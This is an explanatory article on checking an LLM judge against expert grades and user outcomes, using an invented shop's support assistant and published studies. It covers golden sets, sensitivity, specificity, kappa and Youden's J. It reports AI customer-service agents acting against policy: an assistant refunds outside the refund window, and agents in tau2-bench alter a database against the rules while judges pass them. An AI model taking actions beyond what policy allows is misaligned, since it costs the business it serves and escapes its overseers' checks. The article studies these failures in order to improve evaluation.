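# Checking an LLM Judge Against Human Grades and Real User Outcomes

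## What an LLM judge is and what it can be checked against

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another AI system's outputs against written criteria. Companies that run products such as chatbots and search assistants use judges to estimate how good the answers are and to compare a new version of a system with the old one before releasing it. Judges make mistakes, so a team that relies on one has to check its grades, either against people's grades of the same outputs or against what users do after they receive those outputs.

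In practice, a judge is a prompt that gives a model the system's input, the system's output, and the grading criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide on hamel.dev, includes a complete example from Honeycomb, a software company that built an assistant to turn plain-English questions into database queries. The prompt describes the query language, lists guidelines, and gives worked examples, each with an expert's critique and verdict, followed by the new question and query. The model must write a critique before giving a pass or a fail.

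*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two other kinds of judge. One compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie, while the other scores a single answer. Either kind can also receive a reference solution. Comparing pairs takes many judgments when there are many systems to rank, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring answers singly avoids this problem, but the scores can miss small differences and may shift when the team changes the judge model. For teams starting out, hamel.dev recommends a plain pass or fail, arguing that nobody knows what to do with a 3 or a 4 out of 5.

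An LLM judge is useful when there are too many replies for people to grade. Suppose an online shop's support assistant answers 300,000 requests a week. Grading every reply at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or a full working week for 250 people. Human evaluation also requires writing grading guidelines and training graders, as *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (Schultzberg and Ottens, 2024) stresses. An LLM judge can grade a large sample of those replies in hours.

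### One reply, three measurements

The shop's judge checks whether each reply resolves the request correctly under company policy. The shop also records a user outcome, which is something a company measures from live users (some teams call this operational data). Here the outcome is resolution without a hand-off to a person or renewed contact within seven days. The judge's criterion and this outcome both follow the running example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Mårten Schultzberg, 2026). The shop, its customers and its figures are invented.

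A customer writes that her blender has stopped working, gives the order number and asks for her money back. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase and offers repairs after that. The assistant apologises, refunds the full price and tells her when the money will arrive.

The judge receives the conversation and the policy, but nothing in the text gives the date of purchase. The reply is courteous and complete and does what the customer asked, so the judge passes it. An expert from the support team opens the order record, sees that the customer bought the blender 41 days ago, and fails the reply. The customer gets her money and never writes again, so the shop records the request as resolved.

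With three yes-or-no results, two must always match. Which one stands alone depends on the reply, and the same request could have gone differently:

| The assistant's reply | Judge | Expert | Customer over the next seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the full price, against policy | Pass | Fail | No further contact (resolved) |
| Declines the refund, explains the policy, offers a repair | Pass | Pass | Writes again the next day to argue (not resolved) |
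| Offers the repair in one curt line, with a shipping label | Fail | Pass | Sends the blender in, no further contact (resolved) |

In the last row the judge marks the reply down for its tone, which the written criteria never mention.

Much of the disagreement arises because each party sees different information. An expert can look things up, and hamel.dev advises showing the expert details of the user, the state of the system and a means of checking facts. The customer knows whether the blender works again but has no reason to care whether the refund broke a rule. Her silence is also ambiguous, because a case counts as resolved even if the customer gives up and buys from another shop.

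*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case similar to the blender refund. A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends pleasantly, and the judge passes it. Im ran 2,160 conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline and retail customer service. Two annotators graded 120 of them and confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had changed the database against the rules. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the set-up, and giving it the policy document or the full transcript did not help. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy, that model caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. Eleven cases are too few to estimate precise rates, but they show that a judge can miss a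 serious kind of error almost every time.

When Im ran the same judge twice on a conversation, it returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the database with a stored correct answer, on only 56.2% of conversations. A judge's consistency is therefore poor evidence that its verdicts are right. A live support service has no stored correct answers to check them against.

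A team therefore needs to know both whether the judge grades replies as the company's experts would and whether customers fare better when a new version of the assistant earns better judge scores. A yes to one question does not answer the other. In the middle row of the table, the judge and the expert agreed completely, but the customer came back the next morning.

### Comparing the judge's verdicts with human grades

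To test whether the judge grades as the experts would, the team needs a golden set, which is a curated set of outputs that people have graded. Many statistical papers call it a calibration set. For a support chatbot, hamel.dev suggests relying on the customer service director's grades, with a written critique beside each pass or fail. Some companies use several graders instead, who will disagree on some replies, for instance where the policy is vague.

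Say that the shop's experts grade 400 replies, passing 320 and failing 80, and that the judge then grades the same 400. Every reply falls into one of four cells:

| | Experts passed it | Experts failed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passed it** | 304 (true positives) | 32 (false positives) |
| **Judge failed it** | 16 (false negatives) | 48 (true negatives) |
| **Total** | 320 | 80 |

"Positive" here means "pass". The 32 false positives are bad replies that the judge passed, like the one about the blender refund. The 16 false negatives are good replies that it rejected.

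Sensitivity is the share of outputs people passed that the judge also passes, here 304 out of 320, or 95%. Specificity is the share of outputs people failed that the judge also fails, here 48 out of 80, or 60%. This judge recognises good outputs well but misses two in five bad ones, which is a serious fault because its main job is to find bad outputs.

Raw agreement hides the fault. The judge and the experts agree on 352 of the 400 replies, or 88%, but a judge that passed every reply would agree with the experts 80% of the time and have a specificity of zero. For this reason, hamel.dev advises against relying on raw agreement when one grade is much more common than the other. About half the queries in the Honeycomb project were failures, so agreement above 90% was meaningful there.

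Readers should check which grade a team treats as positive, because switching it swaps sensitivity and specificity. Some teams build their judge to catch failures, so they treat "fail" as positive. Im takes the same view in reporting how many failures each evaluator caught. Under that convention, the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. Someone who assumes the wrong convention will conclude that the judge catches 95% of bad replies, when it catches 60%.

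Much of the early confidence in LLM judges comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, judged which of two answers was better, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 85% of the time, and the human graders agreed with each other 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares two anonymous chatbots, showed a similar pattern.

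This result was important, but it is a poor guide to how well any particular product's judge will work. The graders chose between general chat answers and did not have to do tasks such as checking a purchase date against a refund policy. Leaving out ties also removed the cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. Agreement also depended heavily on which models were compared, ranging from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. A team that tests small revisions of a single assistant is comparing versions of similar quality, where agreement was lowest.

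Later work gives no general figure to replace it. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge that checked for violations of one rubric agreed with people 86.7% of the time, close to the 88.9% agreement between people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and people labelled the same material on fourteen questions. Average agreement was about 48% on one question and about 79% on another, and it was low on questions where people also disagreed with each other.

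He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three published benchmarks in which LLM judges had graded software work, such as code summaries. They held out one human grader at a time and measured how well that person agreed with the rest of the panel. The best judge from each original study scored below this human baseline overall, and three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. Results for one model also do not carry over to another. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that early studies of strong judges do not show whether smaller models, run on a company's own machines, grade as reliably. The shop therefore has to measure its own judge on its own replies.

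### Comparing judge scores with what users do

The standard way to answer the question about customers is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product, called arms, and compares what they do. The shop might give half its customers the current assistant and the other half one with a rewritten prompt, then count how many requests in each arm end without a hand-off or renewed contact.

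Random assignment lets the shop attribute a difference to the new prompt. If the shop had switched everyone over in January and compared that month with December, the resolution rate might have risen because the Christmas delivery problems had ended. When chance alone decides who gets which version, impatient customers, broken blenders and late parcels are spread evenly across the two arms, apart from random variation, whose size the shop can calculate. If 71.0% of 20,000 customers in the old arm have their requests resolved and 72.5% of 20,000 in the new arm, the difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.4. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and the prompt is the only systematic difference between the arms.

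In existing logs, customers whose replies passed the judge probably come back less often, but that would not show that improving the judge's score helps customers. The difficulty of the request could produce the whole pattern. A request to track a parcel is easy to answer well and seldom leads to a second message, whereas a disputed charge is harder to answer well and more likely to lead to one.

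Mårten Schultzberg notes in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (2026) that grading stored examples with a judge takes hours, while an A/B test often takes days or weeks. An A/B test also exposes real customers to the new version, which may turn out to be worse.

Spotify calls the two kinds of check verification and validation. Claire Schultzberg and Brammert Ottens took the terms from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 separated verification ("Are we building the product right?") from validation ("Are we building the right product?"). In May 2026, Spotify Engineering's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, by Matilda Ankargren and Mårten Schultzberg, applied the distinction to LLM judges. A judge verifies that an output meets a standard, and an experiment validates that users respond as the team predicted. For the shop, verification means checking whether the rewritten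 prompt produces replies that follow the refund policy, and validation means checking whether more customers get their problem solved.

On this view, the judge is a first filter. Schultzberg and Ottens call such a check a necessary criterion. A version that fails it can go back to the designers, while one that passes still needs a test with real users before release. Spotify's record suggests why a company would want that second stage. Its teams roll back about 42% of their experiments because some secondary measure, such as crash rates or the length of listening sessions, got worse, and according to Spotify Engineering those problems had not shown up in any earlier evaluation. The figure covers the company's experiments in general, many of which may have had no LLM judge, so it is not a failure rate for judges.

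Ankargren and Schultzberg do not rule out that judges will one day track user outcomes closely enough to do some of the validation themselves. A high score on the golden set could not show this, because it concerns single replies. According to Schultzberg's paper, the evidence has to come from a collection of past product changes, with each change's effect on the judge's score and on users. In the paper's archive of 183 past changes, the link between these two effects was weak.

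## Building a set of human-graded examples

To build a golden set, a team has to decide who grades, which outputs they grade, what scale they use, how many examples they need and what happens when graders disagree. These decisions determine what the judge's sensitivity and specificity mean. If the human grades are wrong, high agreement with them is no evidence that the judge is right.

### Who grades

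The hamel.dev guide suggests that a support team rely on one expert. Willison (2024), summarising this advice from the guide's author, Hamel Husain, says a single expert keeps the scores consistent. One expert also costs less than several and leaves no disagreements to settle. The drawback is that nobody will notice the expert's mistakes. For example, the shop's customer service director might dislike replies that open with an apology and fail some of them, although the policy has no such rule. The golden set would then contain good replies marked as bad, and the judge would look wrong for passing them.

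At Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, three operations analysts who knew the business rules graded every example and explained each grade in writing (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). Netflix had three expert writers score each synopsis when it built a judge for its synopses, the short descriptions that help members choose what to watch (Netflix TechBlog, 2026, *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge*). Three graders cost three times as much per example as one, but their disagreements show which examples are hard and where the criteria are vague.

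Experts' time is scarce, so some companies train other people to grade. The food delivery company DoorDash used contractors to grade search results. Miao and Song (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Judge* that each grading cycle took two to five days and that the contractors needed weeks of training before they applied the criteria consistently. A second Netflix team, which built a judge for recommendation explanations, had writing experts define the criteria and write guidelines, which trained raters then applied (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). This approach is limited by how well the guidelines capture what the experts know.

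The right answer can also depend on who is grading. OpenSearch, an open-source search project, gives the example of a tomato. A botanist calls it a fruit, but someone who knows a gardening site's users would file it under vegetables, where those users look for it. The shop wants its judge to apply company policy, so it needs graders who know that policy, which customers usually don't.

### Which outputs to grade

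The simplest method is to grade a random sample of live replies. Apart from chance, the share of bad replies in the sample will match the share in live traffic, so the team can also estimate how often the assistant fails. But a good assistant produces few failures, and specificity is calculated only from failures. The shop's golden set has only 80 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for its judge's 60% specificity runs from about 49% to 71%.

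Kong and colleagues dealt with this by building a benchmark with roughly equal numbers of passes and failures. The explanations it covers are short messages telling a member why Netflix recommends a title, usually by comparing it with something the member has watched. When the online experiments began, the benchmark held about 900 graded explanations, about 54% of them failures, from three sources:

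- Experts wrote some examples by hand, each with a known fault, to cover failures that the other sources could not reliably supply.
- A language model generated others close to the line between pass and fail, and people graded them.
- The rest came from the system that writes the explanations, before Netflix had fully connected it to the live product.

For every failure, a person also wrote down the reason.

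The table shows the effect of balancing if the shop grades 400 replies and its judge has a true sensitivity of 95% and a true specificity of 60%. The margins are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Share of failures in the set | Failed replies | Margin on specificity | Margin on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | ±21 points | ±2 points |
| 20% | 80 | ±11 points | ±2 points |
| 50% | 200 | ±7 points | ±3 points |

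Moving from 20% failures to 50% makes the estimate of specificity much more precise and costs almost nothing in sensitivity.

When a team chooses the mix of passes and failures in its set, the set's pass rate doesn't show how often live outputs pass. Passes make up about 46% of the Netflix benchmark by design. Kong and colleagues say that failures are far rarer among the explanations their system normally generates, and they warn against reading benchmark results as defect rates on live traffic. Raw agreement also changes with the mix. For the shop's judge, it would fall from 88% to 77.5% in a balanced set. A team that wants to know the live failure rate should keep a separate random sample.

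A balanced set gives reliable estimates of a judge's sensitivity and specificity on live traffic only if its passes and failures resemble those in live traffic. The Netflix benchmark contains many deliberately difficult examples, so a judge may well catch a larger share of ordinary failures than of the failures in the benchmark. The benchmark is therefore a demanding test for comparing two judges, but it is less reliable for estimating a judge's error rates on live traffic.

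Failures are also hard to find, because nobody knows which replies failed until someone has graded them. If the shop looked only among replies that the judge failed, every failure in its golden set would be one the judge had caught, and specificity would come out at 100%. Looking among complaints and repeat contacts brings a different bias, because it finds only the failures that customers mind and would miss the blender refund.

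A better method is to sample both replies the judge passed and replies it failed, then correct for the uneven sampling. If the shop draws 200 of each, the earlier figures suggest that the experts would fail about 19 of those the judge passed and 150 of those it failed. A direct count gives a specificity of 150 out of 169, or 89%, which is far too high. In live traffic the judge passes 84% of replies, so out of 300,000 a week it would miss about 24,000 bad replies and catch about 36,000. Weighting the sample to match live traffic brings specificity back to 60%. The estimate still depends heavily on those 19 missed failures, so the shop may want to grade more of the replies that the judge passed.

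### Which scale to use

The main advantage of a longer scale is that it can separate a slightly clumsy reply from one that gives away money, but graders find it hard to use the middle grades in the same way as each other.

Netflix began its synopsis project by having three writers score about 1,000 varied synopses from 1 to 4 against the company's writing criteria and explain their ratings. The writers often disagreed about individual synopses. The team then ran eight calibration rounds of about 50 synopses each, reviewing the disagreements and revising the guidelines. It replaced the 1–4 scores with pass or fail, let writers consult past examples and kept a searchable list of common errors. After the eighth round, agreement among the writers had reached about 80%.

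Some of that gain may come from chance agreement. Two people who pick grades at random, with each grade equally likely, agree a quarter of the time on a four-grade scale and half the time on a pass/fail scale. Raw agreement therefore tends to rise when the scale gets shorter, even if nobody understands the criteria any better. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would give a fairer comparison. Netflix also made several changes over the same rounds, so its result does not show how much the shorter scale contributed.

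DoorDash provides more direct evidence about the middle grades. Its contractors rated how relevant a store was to a search such as "healthy cheap tacos", using four levels from irrelevant to fully relevant. Miao and Song trained a ranking model on these grades, and it scored 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing. To check whether the grades were at fault, they had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the same search-store pairs, 6,824 judgements in all. Disagreement was low where the human grade was "fully relevant" but exceeded 30% at each of the other three levels.

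The company also had staff from several teams review 35 cases by hand and decide the right answer. They found that the original human grade was wrong in 19 of them. That share can't be taken as the error rate for all 6,824 judgements, because Miao and Song do not explain how they chose the 35. If they picked cases where the person and the model disagreed, as in the examples they publish, human errors would be far more common among them than in the full set.

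Many of the graders' mistakes came from missing information or private rules of thumb. One grader marked a pizza shop down for "baked wings" although its menu listed oven-roasted ones. Another gave full marks to a vegan burger-and-fries restaurant for "healthy vegan", apparently assuming that vegan food is healthy. The model also made mistakes, such as calling a store irrelevant for "baked salmon" when the grader gave it 1.0 and the reviewers settled on 0.8. The reviewers' answer is unclear for one café, which sold vanilla milk but no vanilla coffee. In one place Miao and Song praise the model for rejecting the café, but in another they list the agreed grade as fully relevant.

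DoorDash replaced the single relevance grade with several yes-or-no questions. For "healthy cheap tacos", graders now answer whether the store serves tacos or a close equivalent, whether it has items under $12, and whether it offers health-conscious options. Miao and Song say this greatly reduced the differences between human graders and LLM judges, but give no figure.

Yes-or-no questions still require judgement, because someone has to decide that "cheap" means under $12. But that person decides once, in writing, where colleagues can object. A yes-or-no question can also be too crude. DoorDash later found that its judge approved a store for "tacos under $20" if it sold one $12 taco alongside twenty dishes at $25. After fixing several such problems, Miao and Song advise keeping the questions few and simple and avoiding long lists of exceptions, which confuse both people and models.

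The shop could split its criterion in the same way, by asking whether the assistant understood the request, whether company policy allowed what it did, and whether it told the customer correctly what would happen next. A reply would pass only if all three answers were yes. The blender refund would get a no only on the policy question, so anyone reading the golden set could see why it failed.

### How many examples to grade

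Gupta and colleagues say that a few hundred good pass-or-fail grades are enough to build an effective judge. Nubank's own sets for its card-delivery assistant varied widely in size:

| What the judge checks | Graded examples | Share in the rarer class |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 49% |
| Checking of card delivery data | 816 | 43% |
| Conciseness of the response | 246 | 49% |
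| Verification of customer input | 90 | 22% |
| Completeness of the resolution | 90 | 49% |

A team that uses graded examples to improve a judge's prompt cannot also use them to test the judge, because the prompt may fit the quirks of those examples. Nubank used 40% of each set to revise the prompt, 30% to choose between revisions, and the remaining 30% for the final test.

For a set of 90, that leaves 27 test examples. In the set on verifying customer input, only about six of those 27 belonged to the rarer class. Always guessing the more common grade was right 77.8% of the time (21 of 27), and the improved judge was right 88.9% of the time (24 of 27), a difference of only three examples. A 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy would run from about 72% to 96%.

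Nubank reports a margin of plus or minus 0.00 for the same result, which measures how much the score varied when the team repeated the experiment five times. It does not account for the chance that another 27 customers would have produced a different score. The largest set left about 266 test examples, so the judge's accuracy of 82% has a margin of about five points from sampling alone. That is precise enough for many decisions, so "a few hundred" seems reasonable if it refers to the test examples and not to the whole set.

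The number of failures left in the test portion is the most useful number to plan around. To measure its judge's specificity to within seven points, the shop needs about 200 failed replies not used for tuning. If one reply in five is bad, that means grading about 1,000 randomly chosen replies, or fewer if the shop oversamples likely failures and weights the results. A few dozen failures are enough if the shop only needs to find out whether a first draft of the judge is hopeless.

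Kong and colleagues conclude that a modest benchmark with written reasons is more valuable than a large one with only grades. If the expert fails the blender refund because of the purchase date and the judge fails it for being too wordy, their grades match, but the judge will pass the next improper refund that is brief. Netflix counts such a case as an error when it tunes its explanation judges, though a golden set without reasons would count it as a success.

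### Settling disagreements

Nubank settled disagreements between graders by majority vote, which is quick and removes many careless mistakes. If three graders are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Voting helps much less when graders share a misunderstanding. Three contractors who all believe that vegan food is healthy will all give the same wrong grade. A team should also keep the individual votes, because the majority grade alone doesn't show whether the vote was 2–1 or 3–0.

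Discussion can catch errors of this kind. At DoorDash, product managers and other staff reviewed disputed cases, and the company now tests its judge against the agreed grades rather than any one contractor's. Discussion is slower than voting, and the most senior person may get their way. Its main benefit is that people have to give reasons, which often shows that the written criteria were unclear. The people who settle a dispute should not know which grade came from the judge, so that the judge doesn't influence the outcome.

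Several Netflix writers scored each synopsis, and a language model followed the written criteria to combine their scores into a final pass or fail. Writers then reviewed the cases with substantial disagreement. This produced a golden set of about 600 synopses, with a pass or fail and an explanation for each criterion.

This could bias the set towards models. When writers disagree, the merging model's interpretation of the criteria can determine the grade, and an LLM judge given similar guidelines may interpret them the same way. The judge's measured accuracy would then partly reflect agreement with another model. Suppose the merging model decided the grades for 90 of the 600 synopses without further review. If the judge matched 90% of those grades but would have matched the writers' majority on only 60% of the same synopses, its measured accuracy across the set would be 4.5 points too high.

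Netflix reports that its judges agree with the writers at least 85% of the time, which is more than the writers agreed with each other. This could be because a merged grade should contain fewer individual mistakes than one writer's grade. But bias from the merging model would also raise the figure, and the published results are not enough to separate the two effects. The writers' review reduces the risk of bias, although Netflix does not say how much disagreement counted as substantial, how often the model overruled a majority or which model it used.

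Kong and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their project, where one model grades explanations and another from the same family checks its reasons. They say the two models' errors are probably correlated. For the synopses, Netflix could measure the bias by scoring the judge twice on the disputed cases, once against the merged grades and once against the writers' majority grade. Using a model from a different family to merge the grades would probably help, but it would not remove errors that most models share.

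### When more than one grade is defensible

Some disagreements between experts have no right answer. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds after 30 days "in cases of hardship", without defining hardship. A customer asks for a refund on day 34 because she has been in hospital, and the assistant grants it. One expert passes the reply and another fails it, and each can see the other's point.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that more than one grade is often reasonable, and that forcing graders to choose one can make a team pick the wrong judge. The paper compares this forced choice with a "response set", in which graders tick every grade they consider reasonable. On a pass-or-fail scale, a grader can tick pass, fail or both.

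Their model of forced grades is O = F(Eθ*). Here θ* is the share of graders who, after careful thought, would tick only pass, only fail, or both. E describes how often lapses of attention change what they tick. F describes which answer they give when they must choose one, and O is the resulting mix of passes and failures.

For the hospital refund, suppose that 30% of experts would tick only pass, 30% only fail and 40% both, and that nobody makes careless errors. If three-quarters of the undecided experts choose fail when forced, the reply gets 40% passes and goes into the golden set as a failure. If three-quarters choose pass, it gets 60% passes and goes in as a success. The experts hold the same opinions in both cases and differ only in how they break ties, which a language model may do differently from people.

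Suppose the shop tests two judges on 100 replies to choose between them. Eighty replies have one clear answer, and 20 are like the hospital refund. The shop's cautious experts give all 20 a failing grade when they have to pick pass or fail.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 clear replies | 74 | 80 |
| Verdicts on the 20 ambiguous replies | Fails all 20 | Passes 16, fails 4 |
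| Agreement with forced grades | 94% | 84% |
| Agreement when either grade counts as correct on ambiguous replies | 94% | 100% |

With forced grades, the shop would choose Judge A, even though A makes six real mistakes and B makes none. A scores higher only because it breaks ties the same way the experts do.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected using forced grades performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. The typical loss was smaller, but the result shows that the problem can matter in practice.

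One remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever pass and fail are both reasonable. A "maybe" means that the criteria do not settle the case, not that the reply is of average quality, so the option does not undo the move to pass or fail. Graders could also use it to avoid difficult decisions, so the shop should ask them to name the gap in the policy each time. The shop should exclude ambiguous replies when it calculates sensitivity and specificity, and can report them separately. If many of them concern hardship, the best solution is to define hardship.

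### When the criteria change during grading

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises teams to agree on their criteria before giving them to the judge. If one designer thinks "playful" means creative language and another thinks it means bright colours, the judge's grades will reflect that confusion. The advice is sound, but people can rarely write complete criteria before they have seen many outputs.

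Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this difficulty in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) and called it criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them work out their criteria, some of which depend on the particular outputs they see. An expert at the shop might pass 60 replies before she reads one that correctly declines a refund but doesn't mention the manufacturer's warranty. She decides that such replies should fail and grades the rest accordingly. The golden set now contains grades based on two standards, and a judge that applies her final standard perfectly will seem to make mistakes on the early replies.

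In DoorDash's audit, for example, the criteria required a rating of at least 4.7 for a search that asked for the "best" restaurant. One grader gave full marks to a restaurant rated 4.69. Miao and Song listed this as a human error, both because of the rating and because the restaurant mostly served bowls rather than the burgers requested. They later noticed that the DoorDash app rounds 4.69 up to 4.7, so the grader's decision on the rating matched what customers saw.

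Grading in rounds, as Netflix did with its synopses, brings out many of these changes early, but some appear only after launch. Reviewers of Netflix's recommendation explanations kept finding ones that met every required criterion but still read oddly, and the experts revise the guidelines when such a pattern recurs. DoorDash labels each result with the version of the criteria that produced it, so that nobody unknowingly compares scores from different standards.

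When their judge keeps disagreeing with people, Miao and Song also check whether the criteria are at fault, which is how some of the flaws in DoorDash's criteria came to light. However, a team may rewrite its criteria to match the judge, which would raise agreement without improving the judge. Before changing a rule, the shop's experts should be able to justify the change from the refund policy or the customer's situation, without mentioning the judge's verdict. They should then regrade every earlier reply that the new rule affects.

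## Measuring how well the judge agrees with the human grades

The shop can now run its judge on the replies in the golden set and compare the judge's verdicts with the experts'. The first prompt is rarely good enough, so the shop will revise it and repeat the comparison many times. Because it can't test the judge on replies it used to improve the prompt, it has to divide the golden set before it starts.

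### Dividing the golden set

In *AI Evals*, a collection of answers to their students' questions, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar recommend three parts:

- **Training examples (10–20%)** can go into the judge's prompt as worked examples.
- **Development examples (40–45%)** are for revision. After each change, the team compares the judge's verdicts with the experts' grades and reads the disagreements.
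- **Test examples (40–45%)** stay untouched until the team has finished making changes.

Suppose the shop's experts grade 500 new replies, chosen to include extra failures, and pass 300 of them. The shop splits the 500 replies into 100 for the prompt, 200 for revision and 200 for the test, keeping the same mix of passes and failures in each part.

A reply that appears in the prompt can't also be used to test the judge, because the judge can copy the expert's grade. Testing several versions of the prompt on the same replies and keeping the best one also inflates the score, though less obviously. Suppose the shop writes ten versions, each of which would catch 80% of bad replies in the long run. With 80 failures in the test part, chance typically moves each version's score by about 4.5 percentage points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of the ten would score about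 87% on average, and the shop would report that figure instead of 80%. Versions of one prompt share many mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller.

The same inflation affects the development part, so the shop needs a separate test. If the judge does much worse on the test than it did in development, the prompt probably fits the quirks of the development replies too closely, although small samples can also produce a gap. Husain and Shankar recommend going back to development and setting aside a new test part for the next final check. The shop can then add the used test replies to the development part.

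### Agreement, kappa and Youden's J

The shop's first judge had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The shop has since rewritten the prompt, and it now runs the new version once on the 200 test replies:

| | Experts passed it | Experts failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passed it** | 108 | 16 | 124 |
| **Judge failed it** | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge and the experts agree on 108 + 64 = 172 of the 200 replies, so raw agreement is 0.86. Sensitivity is 108/120, or 0.90, and specificity is 64/80, or 0.80. Youden's J is the sum of these two rates minus one, which is 0.70 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes bad replies as often as good ones.

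Cohen's kappa starts from raw agreement and allows for the agreement that would arise by chance. The experts pass 60% of the replies and the judge passes 62%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass 0.60 × 0.62 = 37.2% of replies and both would fail 0.40 × 0.38 = 15.2%, giving a chance agreement of 0.524. Kappa measures how far the judge gets from there towards perfect agreement:

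κ = (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.336 / 0.476 ≈ 0.71

A judge that passes every reply still agrees with the experts on 120 of the 200, or 0.60. Chance agreement is also 0.60, so kappa is 0. Sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0, so J is also 0.

Some teams use the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (here, the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed). The judge that passes everything would still get a fairly high F1 of 0.75. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive. The shop's judge scores 0.89 if "pass" is positive and 0.82 if "fail" is. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) criticise accuracy, precision and F1 on these grounds and recommend J for choosing a judge that will compare models. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.85 for the shop's judge and ranks judges in the same order as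 J.

J suits this purpose because it is the fraction of a real improvement that shows up in the judge's pass rate. The shop's judge passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, so its J is 0.7. If a new version of the assistant turns 100 bad replies into good ones, the judge's count of passes rises by about 70. A ten-point rise in the share of good replies therefore shows up as about seven points, and with a lower J it would show up as even less.

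Kappa and J are almost equal in the shop's test because its passes and failures are fairly balanced. The gap between them grows when one grade becomes much more common. In the table below, only the share of replies that the experts pass changes, while the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.90 and its specificity at 0.80.

| Share passed by experts | Raw agreement | Raw agreement if a judge passes everything | Kappa | J |
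|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.895 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.70 |

As passes become more common, raw agreement rises and kappa falls, although the judge is no better or worse at telling good replies from bad. Once the experts pass 90% of replies, the judge that passes everything has the higher raw agreement. The link between kappa and J is exact. If π is the share that the experts pass and q the share that the judge passes, then

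κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)]

In a balanced set, π is 0.5 and the formula reduces to J. When nearly every reply is good, the numerator shrinks towards zero, while the judge's false alarms keep the denominator from shrinking as fast.

This makes fixed kappa scales risky for judges. Chrome for Developers asks for a kappa of at least 0.61 between human experts. The shop's judge would meet that threshold on a set with 60% passes but not on one with 90%. SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, a copy of a guide for AI coding agents that Husain announced in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, restricts kappa to comparisons between two people. That may be too strict, because the shop can still usefully compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between two experts on the same replies, where the mix of passes and failures is much the same.

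Like the two rates behind it, J carries over to live traffic only if the golden set's passes and failures resemble the live ones.

J can also show an improvement that doesn't appear in raw agreement. The shop's first judge had a J of 0.55. In live traffic, where the experts pass about 80% of replies, the first judge and the new one would each agree with the experts 88% of the time.

### How precise the estimates are

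A different set of 200 replies would have given slightly different rates. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the shop's test and for a smaller test in which the judge gets the same rates.

| | 200 replies (120 passed, 80 failed) | 40 replies (20 passed, 20 failed) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Specificity 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
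| J 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.92 |

Tests of 40 graded examples are common. The SkillsMP guide uses about 100, which leaves about 40 for the test. With a test that small, the shop could not tell a judge that misses 40% of bad replies from one that misses about 8%.

Chrome for Developers suggests an even smaller final test of 15 to 20 new examples, and treats similar scores on it as proof that the judge has not overfitted. If ten of those examples are failures and the judge catches eight, the interval for specificity runs from 49% to 94%. A test that small can expose a very bad judge, but it can't show whether the judge has lost ten or fifteen points since development. Husain and Shankar's advice to put 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in the test set is better, though with 50 failures a specificity of 80% still has an interval from 67% to 89%.

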